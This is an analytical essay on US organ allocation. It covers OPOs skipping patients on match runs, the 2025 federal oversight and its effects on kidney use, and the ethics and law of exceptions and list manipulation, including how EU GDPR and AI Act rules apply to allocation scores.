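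In 2020, OPOs typically began skipping candidates for the second kidney at the 393rd place on the match run, but by 2024 they began at the 28th. A common definition of a hard-to-place kidney requires 100 refusals, so most of the kidneys in 2024 had been refused far fewer times than that when the skipping began.

The median number of centers that had received an offer before the skipping began fell much less, from 14 to 10. An OPO can learn a good deal about a kidney from ten centers, especially if several of them refuse it for many patients at once. But when OPOs skipped before the 100th place, the recorded refusals were less often about the donor or the kidney and more often about the intended patient, who might, for example, have been too ill for surgery. Such a refusal is little evidence that the next patient's surgeon will refuse too.

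The table compares the two kidneys and the people who received them.

| | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from OPO to center, nautical miles | 121.8 | 163.7 |
| Median time in cold storage, hours | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Recipients' median age | 57 | 60 |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Recipients with a college degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
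| Recipients who had not started dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis among the rest | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Giving a mediocre kidney to a somewhat older patient can make medical sense because the kidney doesn't have to last as long, but there is no such reason to favor patients with private insurance or a degree. Centers may be choosing people who have up-to-date tests and can reach the hospital quickly, or the centers that OPOs call may have wealthier patients. Either way, the recipients of the second kidneys had typically spent two fewer years on dialysis.

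Only 14% of the second kidneys went to the center that had accepted the first. Yu and colleagues find this odd, because that center had just shown it would take a kidney from the same donor. In an interview with HCPLive, *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026), Miko Yu says that certain OPOs and centers often work together, including some that are far apart, and that this may influence where a kidney goes.

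The low figure is less surprising given how the researchers selected the pairs. If a center accepted both kidneys in the ordinary way, neither was out of sequence and the donor isn't in the study. The pairs therefore leave out many of the cases in which the first center was willing to take both. Some of the extra storage time is also unavoidable, because the second kidney is usually the one still in storage after the first has gone to a recipient. The relevant comparison is with how long it would have stayed there without the skip, which nobody observed.

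Patients who received the second kidneys survived about as well as those who received the first. After adjustment for age, diabetes, insurance and several other characteristics, their death rate was 0.84 times that of the first group (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.02), and their kidneys failed at 0.87 times the rate (0.70 to 1.08). The adjustment didn't include time on dialysis. People who have spent less time on dialysis tend to do better after a transplant, so this omission could have hidden some harm from the longer storage.

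### What the pairs leave out

Two kidneys from the same donor can differ. One may have a cut artery or a cyst, and the national data don't record such problems. Differences of this kind may have affected which kidney in a pair was placed out of sequence. Of the out-of-sequence kidneys in the pairs, 58% were right kidneys, compared with the roughly half expected if the differences didn't matter. The right kidney has a shorter vein, which makes it harder to implant, so the first surgeon may often have taken the left one.

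A larger limitation is that surgeons transplanted every kidney in the study. Some of the second kidneys might have gone unused if the OPO had kept to the list, but nobody knows how many. OPTN (2025) reports that an OPTN work group recommended that analysts count offers, acceptances and transplants separately to fill the gap in national data on failed attempts.

Whether skipping is worthwhile depends heavily on the missing number. Suppose 10 of every 100 second kidneys would have gone unused without skipping. By the earlier break-even rule, skipping is worthwhile if saving a kidney does more than nine times as much good as an unnecessary skip does harm. Many people would accept that it does, since a saved kidney can give someone years off dialysis, while a skipped patient may get another offer soon. If only one kidney in 100 would have gone unused, the ratio has to be more than 99, which is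 much harder to defend.

The pairs are good evidence that OPOs often skip people for reasons other than the donor's health, but they do little to show that the system shouldn't have any fast route. Joel Adler, a surgeon who worked on the study, said in the same interview that there is "very little debate" that the system needs some form of rescue pathway.

### Livers and lungs

Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, found that the share of livers allocated out of sequence rose from 5% to 18% over those years, and ranged from 2% at some OPOs to 39% at others. If skipping the list saved many livers, OPOs that skipped more should have got more organs from their donors to patients, other things being equal. Henson and colleagues found no such correlation.

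OPOs that skip often may also differ in the quality of the organs they handle. OPTN's plan for dealing with out-of-sequence allocation cites a kidney study in which the OPOs that skipped most also handled more low-quality kidneys. If the same is true for livers, an OPO with difficult donors could skip often, save some organs and still have only average results. Henson and colleagues used adjusted measures, which should remove part of this problem. They also found that centers taking more out-of-sequence livers accepted more offers overall. That supports the OPOs' claim that they go to willing centers, but it doesn't show that the livers would otherwise have been lost.

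The rescue explanation fits lungs better. In *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, Halpern, Singh and colleagues studied 7,914 transplants between September 2021 and June 2024, of which 7.1% were out of sequence. The out-of-sequence lungs were in worse condition by some measures. They transferred oxygen less well, and more of them came from donors whose hearts had stopped (14%, compared with 10% of lungs allocated in sequence). They also traveled farther, a median of 370 nautical miles compared with 239.

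The people who received these lungs were less sick. Fewer had been in intensive care or on a ventilator, and after adjustment they left the hospital sooner and had less early rejection. A surgeon might reasonably avoid putting a doubtful lung into a very fragile patient, but the most urgent patients gain least from this use of discretion, unless the lung would otherwise have been wasted. Halpern and colleagues do not establish whether it would have been, because they too studied only transplanted organs.

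Their data also show how a new allocation model can lead to more skipping. The share of lungs allocated out of sequence rose from 4% to 10% after continuous distribution began in March 2023. HRSA cites a study that recorded 59% more lung offers after the change, and an OPO with more centers to contact has more reason to skip the list.

### The federal crackdown

On February 21, 2025, the US health secretary ordered OPTN to bring list-skipping under control. According to OPTN's plan, the directive required OPTN to tighten its policy on organ offers, write a compliance plan for its members, make any approved fast-track schemes public, and propose a tool to show how often patients were skipped.

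The leaders of OPTN's operations and safety committee answered that skipping was "an attempt to decrease the non-use of organs" by OPOs under a flawed allocation system. They warned that the tasks in the directive would not solve the whole problem. The OPOs' association, AOPO, also blamed federal policy. It said in a statement on newspaper coverage that an OPTN task force had been well on its way to solutions until HRSA halted its work in 2024.

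The government put a dashboard of out-of-sequence transplants online on August 27, 2025. HRSA says it also developed compliance reports for each of the 55 OPOs. The reports compare an OPO's rate of skipping with the national rate and list how early on the match run the skipping begins, as HRSA's *Sample allocation compliance report* shows. They also give the OPO's rate of non-use, so that an OPO can't look good simply by following the list while organs go unused.

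Skipping fell from 19% of deceased-donor transplants in 2024 to 9% by early 2026. According to OPTN records, its Board heard in April 2026 that oversight already seemed to have changed behavior.

Some of the decline could come from a change in record-keeping, since the count depends on the codes staff enter. In one type of open offer, centers have to enter ordinary refusals for everyone ranked above the patient who gets the kidney, and Yu and colleagues say there is no way to tell these apart from real refusals. An OPO that switched to such offers would lower its recorded rate without changing who received the organs. There is no evidence that many did, but a public dashboard gives them a reason to switch.

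### What happened to unused kidneys

If skipping the list had been saving many kidneys, more should have gone to waste when skipping declined. Three researchers, including Reed, who sits on OPTN's Board, compared the 12 months before November 2024 with the 12 months after. In the table, a lower KDPI means a better kidney, and "used" is the share of recovered adult-donor kidneys that surgeons transplanted.

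| KDPI | Out of sequence, before | After | Used, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 8.0% | 5.6% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| 21–34% | 13.5% | 9.5% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| 35–85% | 24.8% | 20.4% | 73.9% | 76.1% |
| 86–100% | 29.6% | 30.7% | 29.6% | 33.4% |
| All | 20.2% | 16.8% | 69.7% | 72.0% |

Skipping fell, kidney use rose, and the number of unused kidneys dropped from 9,083 to 8,047. OPOs cut back on skipping in every KDPI category except the worst, where most kidneys go unused and the rate of skipping hardly changed. This is roughly what we would expect if OPOs gave up their least justified skips first. But about two-thirds of the reduction came in the 35–85% category, where about a quarter of kidneys go unused, so some of those skips may have been worthwhile. The categories are also not strictly comparable between the two periods, because OPTN removed donor race and hepatitis C from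 the KDPI formula at the start of the second, which moved many kidneys into better categories.

The figures put only a loose limit on how many kidneys skipping the list can have saved. The second year had about 780 fewer out-of-sequence kidney transplants. If half of those kidneys went unused instead, that alone would have raised the non-use rate by about 1.4 percentage points. The rate fell by 2.3 points, so in that case other changes must have lowered it by 3.7. If only one in ten went unused, the effect would be 0.3 points, too small to notice among the other changes.

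The new KDPI formula may have made some kidneys look more attractive, but an earlier comparison by OPTN (2025) found that the non-use rate barely changed, from 28.9% before the new formula to 28.7% after. Most of the improvement probably came later in 2025, when oversight was strictest.

OPOs also recovered 1,191 fewer kidneys in the second year. If all of these had been in the worst category, the drop alone would explain more than two-thirds of the improvement. But that category's share of recovered kidneys hardly changed, from 22.1% to 21.7%.

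The crackdown could also be part of the reason fewer kidneys were recovered. An OPO that doubts it can place a kidney fast enough may decide not to recover it, and that loss wouldn't appear in the count of unused kidneys.

The drop more likely happened because fewer people donated. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported an analysis that traced the 2025 decline to frightening news stories about staff preparing patients for organ retrieval despite signs of life. The retrievals did not go ahead, but some people left donor lists. Before that, deceased donation had not declined since 2012, according to a kidney specialist quoted in Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026).

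In the data from He and colleagues, transplants of kidneys from deceased adult donors fell by only 155, or 0.7%, while the number of kidneys recovered fell by 4%. The United States set a record of more than 49,000 transplants in 2025, counting all organs and both living and deceased donors, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip*.

So far, there is no sign that reducing this discretion increased waste, nor proof that it decreased waste. He and colleagues say they could not separate the effect of the new formula from the effects of the other changes. Their data end in October 2025, before the share of skipped transplants reached 9%. If OPOs gave up the least justified skips first, later cuts could waste more organs than the early ones.

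### Objections from lung specialists and patients

For lungs, OPTN tried to remove the reason for skipping by increasing the model's weight for distance, the emergency change described earlier. Its lung committee had opposed the change. In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient groups, wrote to HRSA and OPTN to protest the change.

In their letter, the groups argue that skipping in lung allocation has "largely resolved itself" and that nobody has shown it was doing clinical harm. Moving points from blood type and height to distance, however, would lead to more deaths on the waiting list, according to modeling the lung committee had seen. The patients who are hardest to match are most at risk. The groups also complain that the Board acted without consulting patients. OPTN notes that its rules allow this in an emergency if public comment follows within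 six months.

The letter gives no figures to support its claim that the problem has gone away, and the data from Halpern and colleagues end in mid-2024, when skipping was still common. But the objection is reasonable even if skipping continues. When an OPO skips a distant patient, the decision affects one set of lungs, and someone can ask the OPO to explain it. Giving distance more weight lowers that patient's rank for nearly every donor who isn't close by, and each of those allocations then counts as in sequence.

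### Rules to replace discretion

OPTN's kidney committee has tried to write a fast route into policy. Under the draft outlined earlier, a kidney would qualify after six hours in cold storage or if the donor met two of five medical criteria. HRSA listed several problems with the draft in its July 2025 letter.

An auditor couldn't verify the six-hour condition, because OPTN's computer system overwrites the time stamps that would show how long a kidney had been in storage when the OPO first offered it out of sequence. An OPO could therefore overstate the time without being caught. Members of OPTN's data committee thought the medical criteria would let in many kidneys that don't need special treatment. Centers could also mark every patient as willing to take a fast-track kidney, which would make the fast list about as long as the ordinary one.

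HRSA thought a simpler tool might solve much of the problem. If surgeons could specify in advance, for each patient, which combinations of distance and storage time they would refuse, the computer could leave out hopeless offers like those from Minnesota to the top of the Los Angeles list. The OPO would then reach a willing center sooner without using any discretion. *Fixing a Mismatch*, an article on matching kidneys to patients by age, goes further and proposes changing the ranking itself, giving priority for older kidneys to older patients who live near the donor. The official order would then match what surgeons now do out of sequence.

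Either reform would make the official statistics harder to interpret. OPTN counts an allocation as out of sequence only if it departs from both the match run and policy. Once a fast route becomes policy, kidneys placed through it drop out of the count, and the rate will fall even if OPOs do what they did before.

By January 2026, a work group had delivered new drafts covering the fast route for kidneys, the definition of an offer and enforcement of the rules. HRSA had sent comments by February, but the work was still unfinished in April. OPOs therefore came under pressure to stop skipping before they had an approved national way to quickly place a kidney that was about to be lost. The temporary route for local schemes expires at the end of 2026.

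HRSA also suggested testing the draft's simultaneous offers to several centers, ideally in a randomized trial. A randomized trial could also show whether a fast route saves kidneys. If surgeons use 60% of hard-to-place kidneys under the standard procedure and a fast route would raise this to 65%, a trial would need roughly 1,500 kidneys in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would equal about a tenth of the kidneys that OPOs recover from adults in a year.

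## What is owed to patients the rules did not foresee?

A randomized trial could show how many kidneys a fast route saves, but not how many it would have to save to justify passing over the next patient in line. Even perfect data would not settle such questions. Suppose we knew that one heart candidate would die within three weeks without a transplant but live four more years with one, and that another would die within a year without a transplant but live fifteen more years with one. If only one suitable heart will ever arrive, somebody has to decide whether urgency or years of life matter more. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* notes that no single principle for sharing out scarce treatment is widely accepted, and that most systems combine several.

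People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a patient whom the rule misjudges has a claim to different treatment, and about who should decide.

### Equity as a correction to general rules

The classic argument for departing from a rule is Aristotle's, in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Applied to organs, it runs as follows:

1. An allocation rule has to use general terms, so it suits most patients but not all of them.
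2. The people who wrote it had a purpose, such as giving hearts to the patients in most danger.
3. For some patients, following the rule to the letter defeats that purpose.
4. In those cases, someone should decide as the authors would have decided if they had thought of the case.

Someone therefore needs the power to depart from the rule. Aristotle thinks human affairs vary too much for any general law to fit them all, so such cases don't show that the rule was badly written. He compares a decision made for a particular case to a lead ruler, which masons could bend to the shape of each stone.

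The fourth premise allows people to correct an oversight but not to overrule a deliberate choice. The older liver cancer criteria could not have accounted for histotripsy, so a reviewer can reasonably ask what their writers would have wanted. The heart rules are different because the low status of stable patients on LVADs is intentional. A doctor who finds that status too low disagrees with the policy itself, and equity is no reason to override it for one patient. The UK's five-year limit is harder to classify because its developers chose it deliberately, but it worked against their aim of sending livers to the patients who would benefit most.

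Equity can also count against a patient. Aristotle describes the equitable person as someone ready to take less than the law allows. By that standard, a center whose patient technically qualifies for status 2 but is in little danger should not claim that status. Exceptions do not correct for such cases, since they always raise priority.

Reviewers with no patient on the list can judge better than the treating doctor what the people who wrote the rules would have wanted, so the argument also does not show that the treating doctor should decide.

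Better models would reduce the problem but not remove it. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points out that a rule can fit people more closely if it uses more facts about them, but that most such rules have fixed inputs and cannot use a fact that was missing from their training data. The paper therefore asks decision-makers to take appropriate care to make sure a person is not an exception before they apply the rule. When decision-makers allocate organs, they owe the other patients the same care before they depart from the rule, because a mistaken exception also harms someone.

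### The doctor's two duties

Another argument is that doctors undertake to act in their patients' interest and patients rely on them to do so, so a doctor who kept quiet about a fact that could get a patient a heart would be failing in that duty. Older guidance from the American Medical Association, reprinted by the AMA (2011), gave doctors a duty to do all they can for the individual patient. The current version, *Allocating limited health care resources*, calls the patient's well-being the primary obligation but concedes that policies for sharing scarce resources, including organs, can interfere with that obligation.

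Doctors also have obligations to patients in general. The AMA's *Physician Stewardship of Health Care Resources* (2022) describes careful use of shared resources as compatible with a doctor's duty to each patient. That is easy to accept when a doctor decides against a useless scan, but much harder when two patients need the same heart. *Beyond generic principles*, an article on AI in transplantation, explains that every allocation decision is both a clinical decision about one patient and a decision about fairness among all patients.

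The AMA addresses this conflict by asking doctors to contribute their expertise to writing fair allocation policies, as well as look after their own patients. This supports a doctor's right to ask for an exception, but not to grant one. Similarly, a defense lawyer can argue hard for a client because somebody else decides the verdict. US heart transplant exceptions blur the roles of asking and granting, since the patient gets the higher status as soon as the doctor asks for it.

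### Like cases and absent patients

Opponents of discretion can argue from equal treatment:

1. Two patients with equal claims to an organ should have equal chances of getting it.
2. Discretion makes their chances depend on things that are no part of the claim, such as how often their hospital requests exceptions and how well it writes them.
3. The patients who lose from a request usually don't know about it, and nobody answers it on their behalf.

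They conclude that a rule binding every center is fairer than discretion, even when all the doctors act in good faith.

Defenders can accept the first premise and reply that the misjudged patient differs from others with the same score. *Can clinical ethics committees be legitimate actors in bedside rationing?* distinguishes *horizontal equity*, treating equal cases equally, from *vertical equity*, treating unequal cases differently where there is good reason to. A score that does not account for a growing tumor violates vertical equity by giving the same rank to two patients in different situations. Both sides can therefore appeal to fairness, so the principle does not settle which of them is right.

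Exceptions can be unfair even when each one is correct. Suppose ten patients at ten hospitals share a danger the score does not account for, and three of the hospitals request and receive exceptions. Those three patients now have the right rank, while the other seven are still ranked too low and may have dropped behind the three. Refusing all the requests would treat the ten alike, but it would do little for the seven, and one of the three might die as a result.

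The board would do better to treat each approved exception as a precedent. If a fact justifies moving one patient up, the board should publish it, and every hospital should be able to claim the same priority for patients who share it. Liver allocation already works a little like this when OPTN turns repeated exceptions into standard criteria, though that can take years.

The third premise is harder to answer. A review board reads a case for one patient, written by people who know him, and hears nothing from the patients he would overtake. The board could give its members a summary of those patients' conditions, or ask one member to argue for them, but neither would fully substitute for hearing from doctors who know them.

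### Where advocacy becomes manipulation

The 2018 ethics white paper from OPTN condemns manipulation, which it defines as treatment that is not medically required and that doctors use only to raise a patient's priority. The definition excludes bribery and false reports, which already break the law or OPTN's policies. The paper accepts that manipulation may be good for the patient who gets it, since the benefit of an earlier transplant can outweigh the risks of the treatment. It objects that the criteria then no longer apply equally to everyone, and that patients with similar needs no longer have similar opportunities.

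A doctor who escalated treatment for this reason would also have to tell the patient about the harms, including harms to other people, before the patient could give informed consent. OPTN makes the transplant network and the profession responsible for designing safeguards, rather than expecting doctors to balance their two duties at the bedside.

The phrase "sole purpose" causes trouble in less obvious cases. Suppose a man with a weak heart is in status 4, but his doctor believes his failing kidneys put him in as much danger as patients in status 2. Without a balloon pump, he has a 10% chance of dying before a transplant. A pump would lower that risk by 1 percentage point by supporting his circulation, but raise it by 2 points through complications. It would also qualify him for status 2, and getting a heart sooner would lower the risk by 4 points. His chance of dying with the pump is therefore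 7%. Some cardiologists would use a pump in a patient like him anyway, so the choice is medically defensible.

If manipulating the list means using a treatment solely to raise a patient's priority, the doctor is not doing so, because the pump also supports the patient's circulation. But OPTN also describes manipulation as using treatments that would not otherwise be used, and the pump fits that description. Without the added priority, it would raise his risk from 10% to 11%, and the doctor would have no reason to choose it. The second test is better, because almost any treatment has some medical purpose. Doctors can apply it to their own decisions, although an auditor could rarely prove what they would have done otherwise.

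The doctor's best defense is that the man ranks too low. OPTN's case against manipulation assumes that the patients he overtakes are at least as sick as he is. That assumption is false if the doctor is right about the man's kidneys.

But an exception request would be safer than a pump and would also let reviewers weigh the evidence about his kidneys. So the doctor should choose the treatment that would be best if priority did not exist, and then ask for the exception. If the board refuses, the doctor can appeal. Using the pump to get around the refusal would be manipulation even if the paperwork were accurate. The doctor would have a much stronger case for the pump if there were no exception process.

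*Doctors that “doctor” sickness certificates* considers whether Swedish family doctors who bend the rules on sick notes for their patients may be showing a virtue. It draws on Aristotle's idea of prudence, the ability to bring the facts of a case together with moral principles. But the cost of a generous sick note is spread over many people, while one person may die if a donor heart goes to the wrong patient.

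### US law

The main federal regulation, known as the Final Rule (*Allocation of organs* in the Code of Federal Regulations), requires OPTN to base its policies on sound medical judgment. OPTN must also rank patients from most to least urgent, using criteria that are objective and measurable "to the extent possible".

These requirements are easier to reconcile than they look. Sound medical judgment is a standard for the policy as a whole, and nothing in the section gives an individual doctor the right to override the policy. The words "to the extent possible" let OPTN keep exceptions for dangers that it cannot yet measure well, but they probably don't require OPTN to keep those exceptions once it can measure the dangers well.

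The rule also requires OPTN, if it uses tiers, to have enough of them to avoid grouping patients whose urgency differs substantially. That strengthens the complaint about heart status 4, where the typical exception patient had a higher risk score than the typical standard patient one tier above. But under the rule, life-sustaining technology allows other ways of ranking patients, which gives some legal support to criteria based on pumps.

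Allocation must not depend on where a patient is listed, except when other aims, such as avoiding waste, require it. This rule applies to the written policy, so large differences in how often centers request exceptions don't clearly break it, though they work against its purpose. OPTN must also give the health secretary data on patients whose urgency was misclassified and on those inappropriately kept off a waiting list, the patients both sides of the dispute most need to count.

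A transplant program's right to refuse an organ has the firmest legal basis, because federal regulation requires OPTN's policies to preserve it. *International Principles of Deceased Donor Organ Allocation* connects this right with the duty to do no harm, since the program may judge that an organ is wrong for a particular patient. Anagnostides and colleagues raise the idea of abolishing refusals, which would require changing the regulation. The current regulation might allow penalties for programs that turn down too many usable organs, as long as programs could still refuse in practice.

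### How far EU rules reach allocation scores

Two EU laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, could apply to the allocation scores used in most of the countries that share organs through Eurotransplant. EU law does not govern allocation in the US or UK.

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, explains that the GDPR generally bans fully automated decisions unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent. A transplant usually involves human decisions, because a surgeon has to accept the organ. But for a patient ranked too low to receive an offer, the ranking may be the whole decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. A court could reason the same way about an organ score, although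 a national law with suitable safeguards can permit such decisions.

The European Commission has proposed loosening the ban. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that member states left that change out of a draft compromise. The Council of the EU announced on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed on a position. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing ban therefore still applies.

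The AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, but it probably does not cover MELD, which Germany uses. The EU's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude fixed rules written by people and well-established methods such as linear or logistic regression. MELD seems to fit these exclusions, since it is a fixed formula whose weights came from a related method, and doctors have used it for more than two decades.

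The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disagrees, arguing in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression is covered when it helps decide who is eligible for essential public services. The Commission's reading has an odd result, since a patient ranked too low by a simple score is no better off than one ranked too low by a complex model. A machine-learning model like those researchers have tested for kidneys would be much more likely to count as AI.

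If a score does count as AI, it could fall into either of two high-risk categories. The first covers systems that public authorities, or private bodies acting for them, use to decide who gets essential services, including healthcare. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that ranks people for limited hours of home care, which is quite close to ranking them for organs. The second covers medical devices that need outside approval. *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, adds that the guidelines are not binding.

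A score would still be classified as high-risk even if a doctor checked its output. The European Commission does not accept human oversight as a way to avoid that classification, and treats it as something the provider of a high-risk system must arrange.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for uses such as public services from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. The rules for regulated products such as medical devices will apply from August 2, 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Public authorities may have until August 2, 2030, to bring systems already in use into compliance, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

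Even then, the Act would not settle the dispute over discretion. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or override its output, but they could work for the allocation body and have no patients of their own on the list. Their role would be closer to a review board's than to a treating doctor's.

### Who answers for a death?

Most legal experts hold the doctor responsible for an ordinary treatment decision even if an AI system recommended it, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. Doctors can be liable for negligently following bad advice, and may one day be liable for ignoring a tool that has become standard. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a 2024 Italian review, found no case law on the question yet and warned that fear of liability pushes doctors toward standard care.

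Experiments suggest how jurors might react. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* reports a later trial in several countries, which also suggests that following AI advice can protect doctors.

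These studies concern one doctor and one patient, whereas a decision about priority also affects patients the doctor never meets. If a doctor follows the allocation model and a patient who was ranked too low dies waiting, responsibility depends on what the doctor knew. If the doctor could not have known about the error, the body that runs the model is responsible, especially if it had heard about the fault and left patients no way to appeal. If the doctor knew a specific fact missing from the model, such as a growing tumor, and did not report it, the doctor shares the blame.

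Patients also need to know that a score exists before they can question it. The AMA wants allocation policies explained to patients who are denied a scarce treatment, but Sarah Meredith learned of the UK's score by accident.

Suppose a doctor obtains an exception and someone who was passed over dies. Say the exception moved the patient ahead of ten others for a heart, and each of their surgeons would independently have had a 10% chance of accepting it. The first of the ten had a 10% chance of receiving the heart, and the tenth had about 4%. There is a 65% chance that one of them would have received it, but no family can show that their own relative probably would have. A negligence claim usually depends on showing that, so the family of a patient who died would almost certainly lose in court, even if they somehow found out about the exception.

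The family of a patient who died because nobody requested an exception is in a better position to sue, because they can point to the doctor and to the missing request. Fear of lawsuits is therefore likely to encourage doctors to request exceptions. As requests become routine, a hospital that makes few of them could look negligent, even if it has good reasons.

Courts can do little for the patients who were passed over, so review boards and auditors have to protect them. These reviewers should judge an exception by what the doctor knew and recorded at the time, because a justified exception can still end in a death. If one patient has a 30% chance of dying before the next heart arrives and another has a 10% chance, the first patient should get the heart, other things being equal, but the second patient will still die waiting one time in ten.
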